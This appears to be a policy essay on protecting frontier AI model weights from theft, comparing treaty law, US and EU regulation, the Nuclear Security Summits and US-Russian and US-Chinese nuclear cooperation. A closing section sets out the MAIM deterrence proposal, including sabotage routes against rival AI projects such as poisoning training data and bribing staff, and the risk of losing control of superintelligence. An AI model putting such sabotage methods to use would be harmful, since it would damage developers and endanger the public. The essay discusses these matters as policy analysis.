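Several clauses in the nuclear Convention and its Amendment would help a state thief if an AI treaty copied them. Under the Convention, some acts are offences only if done "without lawful authority", and it doesn't specify whose authority counts, so a hacker employed by an intelligence service could claim authority from the government that ordered the theft. An AI treaty should accept only the authority of the weights' owner, under the law of the country that holds them. The Amendment also excludes the official duties of military forces,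 as long as other international law governs them. Many state hackers are military officers, and international law has no clear ban on peacetime spying, so with the same exclusion in an AI treaty, states would argue about whether any rule applied to those officers.

The duty to prosecute or extradite wouldn't help much either. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, and China doesn't extradite its own citizens. If a Chinese hacker stole weights on the orders of the Chinese government, Chinese prosecutors could formally receive the case and then drop it. American prosecutors could do the same for an American who stole from DeepSeek for the National Security Agency.

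In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi set a precedent for a direct promise when they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions into American businesses decline for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also left each side free to spy for national security. Model weights have both commercial and military value, so a government caught stealing them could say it did so for national security and had kept its promise.

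A treaty that explicitly covered only criminals, terrorists and rogue employees would still be worth having. It would leave them fewer places to hide, and a government that had been formally warned about stolen model weights in its territory couldn't later claim ignorance. But a state's membership wouldn't be evidence that it doesn't steal from other members.

### Domestic laws that could carry the treaty

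A treaty of this kind works through national law, and the closest match for AI is the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the duty in the Act still applies to it. Like the nuclear Convention, the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

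California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the law with the whistleblower protections, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for that protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign government stole a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule.

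New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the version the legislature first passed, developers would have had to report a theft of model weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. A treaty contact point would need a similar rule, since a warning is most useful before the harm happens.

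Neither state could carry out a treaty for the whole country. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so state law is an uncertain foundation.

Federal measures are patchier. Prosecutors can charge thieves under trade secret and economic espionage laws, as they did with Linwei Ding. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That requirement closely resembled the nuclear Convention's rule on exports, but the department dropped it in May 2025 before companies had to comply. The defence authorisation act passed that December required the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys.

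### RAND's four options

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways the United States could improve AI developers' security. They drew on interviews and on seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems worked less well if the institution in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties were weak.

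| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress makes them binding on every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Agencies buy only from developers that meet the standards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
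| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and receive intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | None |

These ratings are judgements based on other industries, since nobody has tried all four on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues don't favour any of the four. They think the choice should depend on how dangerous one expects AI to become and how much one trusts the market to respond.

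A treaty would narrow the choice, because a government can't promise other countries that its developers will protect their weights if a developer is free to refuse. Only binding standards would fully support the protection clause. They are also the only one of the four options that RAND designed with foreign states in mind. Under these standards, regulators could inspect developers in person, try to break into their systems, require quarterly reports on risk, and suspend operations if a developer failed to correct its faults. A government could then include the results in its national report, along with the text of its law.

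Binding standards need an act of Congress, which could take years. Federal purchasing rules could start sooner and build on the Defense Department's work, but a developer with plenty of private customers could avoid them by giving up government business. Certification by a consortium would also be quick, but the developers would be setting their own test, much as the nuclear industry did when it hired Wackenhut to attack plants that Wackenhut guarded.

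RAND's version of binding standards would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. To avoid this kind of conflict, the Fundamental Principles call for a regulator independent of anyone promoting nuclear energy. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

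## Keeping leaders' attention: the Nuclear Security Summits

By early 2010, nearly five years after states adopted the Amendment to the Convention on physical protection, only about a third of the countries needed to bring it into force had ratified it. Nuclear security rarely reached the presidents and prime ministers who could speed this up. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, US President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. To get other leaders' attention, he invited them to a summit, and between 2010 and 2016 leaders met four times to announce what their countries had done. The meetings got some dangerous material moved sooner, but attention faded when they ended. Governments have also held summits on AI since 2023, where the main pledge to protect model weights came from companies.

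### House gifts and gift baskets

| Summit | Countries attending | Joint pledges by groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | None |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | 18 |

Each leader had a senior official, known as a sherpa, who spent many months preparing for the summit. The sherpas negotiated a joint communiqué that every country had to agree to, so any country could block a firm commitment. The leaders themselves had little time to negotiate. Tobey (2016) notes in *Descending From the Summit* that a ten-minute speech from each leader would have filled more than eight hours in 2010. The organisers also had the leaders discuss an imagined nuclear emergency.

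The American hosts wanted more than a cautious communiqué, so they asked each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step that the country would take or had recently completed. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, count 60 of these in 2010, including promises to ratify treaties and open training centres. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets". Any participant could propose one, and nobody outside the group could veto it. At the Seoul and Hague summits, between three and 35 countries signed each basket.

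Leaders knew they would meet again in two years, and most didn't want to arrive with nothing to report. Before the Seoul summit, countries rejected a standard reporting form, but more than 90 per cent submitted voluntary progress reports in 2012 and 2014. Many had previously published very little about their nuclear security. But each country chose what to include, so a report could describe a new training centre and leave out a badly guarded reactor.

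### What the countries delivered

The clearest result was the removal of material. Cann and colleagues report that countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium during the summit years. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. Sources differ on how many countries got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, list 14 between December 2010 (Serbia) and August 2017 (Ghana), while Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, give a total of 18 by the last summit.

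The Nuclear Security Summit website also lists 24 research reactors and isotope plants in 15 countries that stopped using highly enriched uranium or shut down. Countries improved security at 32 buildings that store weapons-usable material and installed radiation detectors at 328 border crossings, airports and seaports. Voluntary payments into the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016.

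Pledge totals are much less informative. The White House (2016) counted over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and considered more than three quarters of them fulfilled. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 over all four. One extra summit can't explain the difference, so the two counts must define a commitment differently. Countries can also easily achieve a high fulfilment rate when they choose their own pledges and can include work they have nearly finished.

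### The pledge to follow IAEA guidance

The most ambitious gift basket came from the 2014 summit in The Hague. The three countries that hosted summits, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, proposed it, and 35 countries signed. The IAEA then circulated it as INFCIRC/869, an information circular that any member state could join. NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* sets out its four commitments:

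- subscribe to the IAEA's fundamental principles of nuclear security;
- meet the intent of its more detailed recommendations;
- keep improving through self-assessment and periodic reviews by outsiders, and act on what the reviewers recommend;
- make sure that the people responsible for security are demonstrably competent.

The IAEA's recommendations are voluntary, but a country that joins promises to reflect them in its own rules, which its operators must then obey. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, called the result "the closest thing we have to international standards".

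The first signatories included four nuclear-armed countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Jordan joined in 2015. China and India followed around the time of the last summit, while Russia and Pakistan stayed out, according to Bunn's *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). Switzerland joined in 2020, according to a later addendum to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014).

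Nobody checks whether signatories keep the pledge, and the promise to host reviews has no deadline. India appears not to have hosted an IAEA review mission in the ten years since it joined. NTI suggests that signatories publish summaries of their reviews and regular updates on what they have fixed, so that other countries can judge whether they are keeping the pledge. The pledge doesn't require them to publish either.

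### How much the summits caused

Much of this work began long before the summits. By the end of 2008, American programmes had helped convert 52 research reactors in 30 countries to safer fuel and moved nearly two tonnes of weapons-usable material to secure storage in the United States or Russia. That is more than the total for the summit years. Cann and colleagues describe some of the removals made in the summit years as long-held goals that the summits accelerated.

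Tobey, who helped run the American programmes until 2009, thinks the summits did speed up the work. Many removals, reactor conversions and security improvements needed only final approval, especially before the first summit, and that approval was held up mainly by bureaucracy. A fixed date on which the president or prime minister would have to say something gave ministries a reason to sign. Gary Samore, who managed the early summits for Obama, called them "an action forcing event".

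The dates fit this account. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 11 countries as eliminating their highly enriched uranium between the first summit and the last. Three of them finished in the month of a summit: Mexico and Ukraine in March 2012, and Argentina in April 2016. If the timing were random, we would expect fewer than one of the 11 to finish in a summit month. Some governments may only have timed their announcements to the summits, but others probably sped up the shipments themselves.

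The summits seem to have influenced whether Ukraine gave up its highly enriched uranium, as well as when. Pomper (2016), in *Nuclear Materials*, describes nearly two decades of failed American attempts to remove 234 kilograms of it from Ukrainian research sites. Ukraine agreed after Washington made the country's place at the summits conditional on the removal, and the last of the uranium left for Russia two years before Russian troops entered Crimea. The same offer failed with Belarus, which promised in December 2010 to give up its stock and expected an invitation to the Seoul summit in return. Belarus suspended the deal in August 2011, after the United States imposed new sanctions. An invitation could influence a government that wanted better relations with Washington, but not enough to outweigh a serious dispute.

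It is harder to credit the summits with the Amendment's ratifications. Of the 53 countries that took part, 18 had ratified it before the first summit and 30 more had done so by 2018, but 52 countries that never attended also ratified in those years. Among countries that hadn't ratified before the first summit, participants were about twice as likely to do so as the others. This suggests the summits had some effect, although participants also had more nuclear material to protect and so more reason to join. The summits' effect on review missions looks small. The IAEA sent about 3.4 a year from 1996 to 2009 and about four a year from 2010 to 2016.

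The summits probably sped up much work that officials already wanted to do, and occasionally resolved problems that officials couldn't. The earlier work was useful because uranium removed from a weak site two years early is safe from thieves for those two years. There is much less evidence that the summits improved everyday protection. Malin and Roth name six countries that still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the 2014 summit.

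### Who and what the summits left out

The organisers invited only some countries because they thought a meeting of nearly 200 leaders would achieve little. They chose participants from different regions and political camps, hoping that others would accept whatever the group agreed. Laura Holgate, the chief American sherpa, acknowledges in a chapter of the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that the guest list caused lasting resentment. The excluded countries also had no share in the pledges when the work moved to the IAEA, where every member has a say.

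Military stocks were a much bigger omission. The leaders' communiqués covered all nuclear material, including material in weapons, but most of their specific pledges concerned the much smaller civilian stocks. In 2016 a few countries offered a statement on the importance of securing military material, and NTI found that several others wouldn't sign "even this modest statement". The summits also avoided the growing civilian stocks of separated plutonium, an omission Pomper attributes to the power of the reprocessing industry in countries such as France.

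Russia attended the first three summits but declined to attend in 2016, after its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine. The two countries held roughly 80 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material, so the last summit lacked one of the two most important governments. Malin and Roth complain more generally that the participants picked "low-hanging fruit". This was partly because the pledges were voluntary, and leaders seldom volunteer for the most difficult commitments.

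### After the last summit

By 2016 the leaders were tired of the subject. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, who had prepared a different Belgian leader for each of the four summits, compared the mood to that of tourists who had already seen the sights. In the final communiqué (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), the leaders announced the end of the summit process "in this format".

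The summits left behind action plans for five organisations, including the IAEA and Interpol, though Bunn thought the plans added little to what these bodies were already doing. They also left behind the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials still meet once a year. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016) lists 40 governments that support the group, including China and India but not Russia. The group kept the sherpas in touch but couldn't give them a deadline to meet in front of their leaders. American diplomats tried to get countries to bring new pledges to an IAEA ministerial conference in December 2016 and largely failed. Within two years, Holgate wrote, working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

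NTI's Nuclear Security Index provides similar evidence. It scores countries mainly on published laws, treaty membership, stocks of material and conditions such as corruption. NTI reported in the 2020 edition that progress had slowed significantly, and in the 2023 edition that conditions were getting worse in dozens of countries, for the first time since the index began in 2012. NTI still counted 22 countries with weapons-usable material that year, the same number as Kutchesfahani and colleagues in 2018.

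The end of the summits can't explain all of this. The easy removals were already done, and most of the remaining countries either have nuclear weapons or strong reasons to keep their material. War and political instability also lower a country's score. Neakrase blames the loss of attention partly on the pandemic, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, any of which might also have crowded out a fifth summit.

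Groups of countries still use some of the summits' method, and issued two new joint statements at the IAEA's 2024 conference. The results that lasted best were those that needed no further attention, such as the removal of uranium from a country, which is rarely reversed. Promises to keep improving were less durable because they depend on someone remembering them.

### What companies promised at the AI summits

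The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The nuclear summits kept to one narrow subject for six years, whereas the AI summits moved within 15 months from safety to a broad agenda that included jobs, investment and access to the technology. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration.

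The main pledge on protecting weights came from Seoul, where companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased weights. They also promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

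An outsider can check whether a company has published a framework. METR counted 12 companies that had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and 11 of the 12 policies covered the security of weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, shows that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed and published. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but not published, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

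The Seoul pledge on model weights is almost impossible to break, because a company can keep it by spending some money on security. A developer could honour it in full and still lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic signed the pledge, which mentions insiders, but its main security standard excludes the most dangerous ones. Companies can also change their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

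Governments signed separate declarations at these summits, mostly about studying risks, testing models and sharing the benefits of AI. In the main declarations, no state appears to have promised to make developers on its territory protect their weights. This is a large gap by nuclear standards, because the nuclear system starts from the state's responsibility. A company can't promise that its competitors will meet the same standard, or that its government will catch spies.

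### What governments could bring to a summit

A government's house gift for AI would have to be specific enough for others to tell whether the government had kept its promise. For example, the government could promise that before the next summit, an independent team will carry out an SL3 mock attack on every developer in the country that trains models above an agreed threshold. A smaller group of countries could sign an AI version of INFCIRC/869, promising to adopt a common security level and host foreign reviewers, without waiting for a hundred countries to agree. The AI version should also set a review date, which INFCIRC/869 lacks.

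The guest list for AI summits could be short, because few countries have frontier developers or the data centres that run their models. But it would have to include both the United States and China to cover most of the leading models, and Russia left the nuclear summits over a dispute unrelated to nuclear security.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI developer that improves its security alone falls behind its competitors, so its government has a reason to wait for others. Tobey argues that voluntary pledges suited nuclear security because a country that improves its protection alone becomes safer and gives up almost nothing. Governments could reduce the problem for AI with conditional pledges. Each would announce the security level it was ready to require, and the requirement would take effect once the other named countries had made the same announcement. Going first would then put a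 country's developers at little disadvantage, although one reluctant country could hold up the rest.

Few steps in AI security would be as final as shipping uranium abroad. A developer could announce that it had cut the number of sites holding its weights from 30 to five, then copy the weights to a sixth the next day. Laws and specially built hardware are harder to reverse, so they would make better gifts than a reduction in copies. Two years between meetings would also be too long, because models are quickly getting better at hacking. Sherpas could meet every few months to update the technical terms, and leaders could join them once a year, perhaps alongside the G20 meeting of large economies. Malin and Roth wanted to continue the nuclear summits there.

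## Helping a rival protect what it holds

Russia let American engineers work on the security of its nuclear sites for two decades before it left the nuclear summits. The United States paid for much of that work because a thief who stole uranium in Russia could sell it to terrorists planning an attack on America. A government might want a rival's AI models well protected for the same reason. But it might also hope to steal or sabotage those models itself, and better protection would make that harder.

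### Scientists and ministries in Russia

The Soviet Union left Russia with an estimated 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Soviet sites had relied on watching workers closely and punishing them severely, which worked badly once the state and the economy collapsed, as the thefts at Luch showed. In November 1991 the US Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act, which set aside $400 million of the defence budget to help secure Soviet weapons and materials. Only about $10 million of this went to protecting and accounting for nuclear material.

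Talmadge, in *Striking a Balance* (2005), describes how slowly the American and Russian governments spent the money. Three American departments had to agree on every position, and the two sides had about one significant exchange every few months. Russian officials distrusted American motives and didn't want to admit they had a problem. In September 1993 the governments agreed to improve security on a production line for low-enriched fuel at Elektrostal, near Moscow. That fuel was almost useless for making a bomb, and the agreement did not improve security for the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site.

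Weapons scientists moved faster. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had already run joint physics experiments with their counterparts at Arzamas-16, a secret weapons centre left off Soviet maps. In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a new under secretary at the US Energy Department, allowed the laboratories to arrange security work directly. Within six weeks, the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, signed six contracts at Arzamas-16. The Russian scientists built a model protection system and showed it to managers from other sites in 1995. According to the James Martin Center's history of the cooperation, the Russian minister for atomic energy liked the demonstration so much that he had it moved to his headquarters.

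The scientists' early work included some of Russia's most sensitive sites, so Talmadge rejects the idea that they simply did the easy jobs first. He blames the slowdown of the late 1990s mainly on officials in both capitals, who took control of the details as budgets grew. By 2005, after 13 years, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the loose material. But even the scientists had needed approval from Curtis and the Russian minister before they could start.

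### What the Americans paid for

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how the Energy Department improved security at buildings in two stages. In the first 6 to 12 months, workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, put seals on containers and introduced the two-person rule. Over the next 18 to 24 months, they added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts. The first stage mostly delayed outsiders, while the second also protected against insiders.

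By the end of September 2006, the department counted 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as "secured", out of 210 it planned to work on. The count was generous because a building qualified after the first stage of work, even if the department still planned the second. American agencies had also improved 62 of the 97 Russian warhead sites on their list. The work on buildings had cost about $1.3 billion, and the work on warhead sites about $920 million.

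Later spending totals differ. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a second report with the same main title, puts spending on Russian sites with nuclear material at more than $1 billion. The James Martin Center gives roughly $4 billion in Energy Department funding over 20 years, a figure that probably covers a wider range of work. In its last years, the programme concentrated on 25 Russian sites. Between two rounds of assessments of these sites' ability to maintain their own security, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half.

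### Arguments over access

The Energy Department wanted to see each building before, during and after the work, to check that contractors had installed the equipment and nobody had stolen the money. Russia at first refused access to most sites. Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, reports that after several years Russia allowed Americans into most buildings with weapons-usable material and nearly all of its permanent warhead stores. Russia needed the money, and years of joint work had made the visitors more familiar. Where a visit was too sensitive, the Americans sometimes accepted photographs, videotapes or a written statement from the site's director.

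In 2007 Russia was still keeping the US Energy Department out of two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material. Russia's security service, the FSB, suspected that the visits were a cover for spying, and its objections carried more weight as the country became richer and needed less help. Russian officials also resented being treated as aid recipients and having too little say in plans for their own facilities.

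A foreign team at an AI company would face the same suspicion. The American experience suggests that access depends on what the host gets in return. A developer that needs neither money nor advice therefore has little reason to let in a rival's engineers.

### The break in 2014

US-Russian cooperation ended in stages. The main legal agreement expired in 2013, and Russia refused to renew it because it considered the terms on tax and liability unfair. A replacement covered civilian sites and the weapons laboratories but not the Defence Ministry, so American work at warhead storage sites stopped. Russia also considered the job essentially finished, but American specialists disagreed, especially about the threat from insiders. Roth notes that Russian rules didn't require sites to look for repeated thefts of small amounts, which was how the engineer at Luch had stolen his uranium.

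After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and barred Russian scientists from research in Energy Department laboratories, but it tried to continue the security work. Russia, which had valued the scientific work more, ended most of the security work in December, leaving upgrades at eight sites of its state nuclear company without American funding, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress also began to prohibit most new spending on nuclear security in Russia.

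At one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished. At another, the Americans had agreed to spend $1 million to move the guards' building closer to the material, but Russia withdrew before signing. GAO found in its 2020 report that few Americans had visited the sites since 2014 and that little specific information about them was available. Outside experts thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against intruders but was probably not protecting the material adequately against its own staff.

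The fences and alarms still protect people outside Russia if the sites maintain them, but other countries no longer have good evidence that the sites are doing so. An AI agreement that relied on visits could also stop providing evidence during a crisis, when governments would most want reassurance.

### A smaller effort in China

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts a similar attempt with China. Joint projects on protecting and accounting for nuclear material began in the late 1990s, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating the technology to Chinese officials. The following year, a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs of American warheads. An official American panel agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying, but thought it might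 be valuable to keep contacts between scientists. China ended its contacts with the American laboratories anyway.

Attempts to restart the cooperation failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. A Chinese general wanted the United States to state in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", since that would contradict what many in Washington believed about the Cox Report.

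China's civilian institutes did resume work with the Americans. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material. In 2011 they agreed to set up a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, which opened in Beijing in March 2016 to train guards, inspectors and other specialists. Hecker believes the cooperation improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, but he led Los Alamos when the work began and has an interest in its success. He acknowledges that the Americans don't know how much of it reached China's weapons sites.

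### Why a simple lock was easier to share

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, published a study in 2024 of when the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. Its central example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone without the right code from arming a warhead. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. The early locks were fairly simple, so a Soviet engineer who knew that such a lock was possible could design one without either country showing the other its warheads.

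Later locks were part of a weapon's electronics, so advice on fitting them would require one side to learn how the other's warheads worked. As Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding concludes that sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because both sides risk exposing secrets. This fits the Chinese case, in which specialists asked about these locks when a former director of Los Alamos visited their test site. He supported helping them but couldn't persuade his government. The Americans also suspected that a Chinese warhead could go off if an accident detonated its explosive at a single point. Correcting that fault would mean discussing the bomb's design.

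The evidence comes from a few cases that differed in politics as well as technology, so it can't show how much complexity alone mattered. The Russian programme also complicates the argument, because a fence is as simple as an early lock, yet Americans who paid for a fence wanted to see it. Sharing an idea requires less trust than paying for equipment, because the giver doesn't have to check what the recipient does with it.

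### Which AI protections could cross the border

Many protections for model weights are closer to the early lock than to the later ones.

| Measure | How a rival could get it | What sharing it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for copying weights | Published guidance | Almost nothing |
| Fingerprint checks on model files | Free software | Almost nothing |
| A cap on outgoing data | A published design | Little, if each developer keeps its settings secret |
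| Chips that keep weights encrypted in use | Buying the chips | Flaws in the chips, and computing power that the rival could use for training |
| Mock attacks by foreign experts | Admitting the experts | The developer's network and the testers' best methods |

American developers could publish the first three without asking what Chinese developers did with them. The last two would need far more trust, and the chips might strengthen the rival as well as protect its models.

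Sharing research on making AI models behave safely carries a similar risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that some safety methods also improve a model's performance. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more useful as well as less likely to give harmful answers. Tests of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons can involve military secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technology.

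Helping a rival protect its model weights seems less likely to improve its models than helping with safety research, because better security doesn't make a model more capable. The main drawback for the helper is that the rival's models become harder to steal.

### Criminals and each other's spies

The United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists and criminals. A gang that stole a model from a company in either country could use it against hospitals in the other. CNA (2023), an American research organisation, recommends that rivals cooperate where neither side gains much more than the other, and gives nuclear security as an example. Protecting AI models from criminals seems to meet that condition. Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute credit the success of the Russian nuclear security programme to the urgent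 interest that Russia and the United States both had in it from the start.

Theft by each other's intelligence agencies is different, because each government may want to stop the other's spies while still using its own. Suppose American help would cut the yearly chance that criminals steal a Chinese model from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and such a theft would do $50 billion of harm to Americans. The help would be worth about $1.5 billion a year to the United States, but it would also make the model harder for American agencies to spy on. Helping would make sense only if those agencies expected to lose less than $1.5 billion a year as a result. As models become more dangerous in criminal hands, the case for helping gets stronger, but governments may also want more to spy on them.

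As a compromise, each country could help the other reach SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups, and go no further. But as AI makes hacking easier, a developer may need something like SL4 to keep criminals out, and that would also keep out many spies.

The United States would also gain more than China from a mutual promise not to steal models. It has more closed models at the frontier, whereas several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal. China would probably want something in return for such a promise.

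### What the two countries have discussed

Official talks have concentrated on AI risks other than model security. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI, fraud and infectious disease as promising subjects for cooperation but did not mention protecting models. In 2026 the American accusations of distillation made a joint project on model security harder to defend at home.

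Scientists went a little further at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, called for more investment in information security as part of a wider statement on controlling advanced AI, but they couldn't commit their governments to anything.

Nuclear specialists have kept up a similar unofficial channel. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official American-Chinese engagement on nuclear security, but that experts from both countries met in July 2026 at the centre their governments had opened ten years earlier. Thorpe, writing for NTI, explains that such meetings can continue when official ones become too difficult politically. RAND adds that experts who already know each other can help governments cooperate later. The experience of Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 supports that view, although scientists at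 the two laboratories could act on their friendship only after both governments let them.

### The easier case of allies

The United States and the United Kingdom need less persuading to help each other. Their AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute has since tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off, which is access a company would be very unlikely to give a rival government.

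The United States and Britain can draw on a 1958 nuclear agreement under which they exchange secret information about weapons. Even these close allies took time to reach that point. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and confidence suffered again in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Allies may doubt each other's vetting even when they trust each other's intentions. For AI, the two countries could start by sharing threat intelligence, setting common standards for mock attacks and accepting each other's staff clearances. All three steps would be unrealistic between Washington and Beijing today.

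### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rivals should stay able to damage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

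Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The state could lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. To prevent this, the rivals could corrupt the training data, bribe or blackmail an employee, attack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expects this response has less reason to start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the leading powers are already in this position, and that it could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

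Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep large data centres vulnerable to attack, and suggest an understanding that states won't fortify them. The precedent is the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit their missile defences so that each would remain exposed to the other's weapons. They also propose that states build data centres far from cities, agree on how escalatory each kind of action is, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

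A state that relied on this threat would not want its rival's protection to be too good. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers should be able to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to leak a model for ideological reasons, but shouldn't try to stop the most capable states. They argue that trying to do so would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies and make an attack more likely. They consider the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction far more dangerous than its theft by a rival superpower. They also cite the Nunn-Lugar programme as a reason to urge China to keep its AI chips from terrorists.

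Parts of this position are consistent. A cap on outgoing data makes weights hard to steal but does not protect the power station next door, so a state could help a rival with the cap and still be able to shut down its training. Other protections are harder to limit to particular attackers. If two people must approve every change to the training code, an employee will find it as hard to plant a fault for a foreign agency as for terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or an iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company that repaired such flaws to keep criminals out would also leave foreign governments with less idea of how close it was to superintelligence, and they might attack on a guess. Inspections could replace some of the lost information, but only if the rival let the inspectors in.

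Critics doubt that the threat would work even against a poorly protected project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that governments can't see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act, and can't be confident that sabotage would stop it for long. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an advance in AI research might involve no new building or obvious test. Jason Ross Arnold warned that this uncertainty could lead a state to attack too early or too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable projects, and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear deterrence also worked despite vague threats, which lends their reply some support, but a vague threat is more dangerous when a state has to strike before the event it fears rather than after it.

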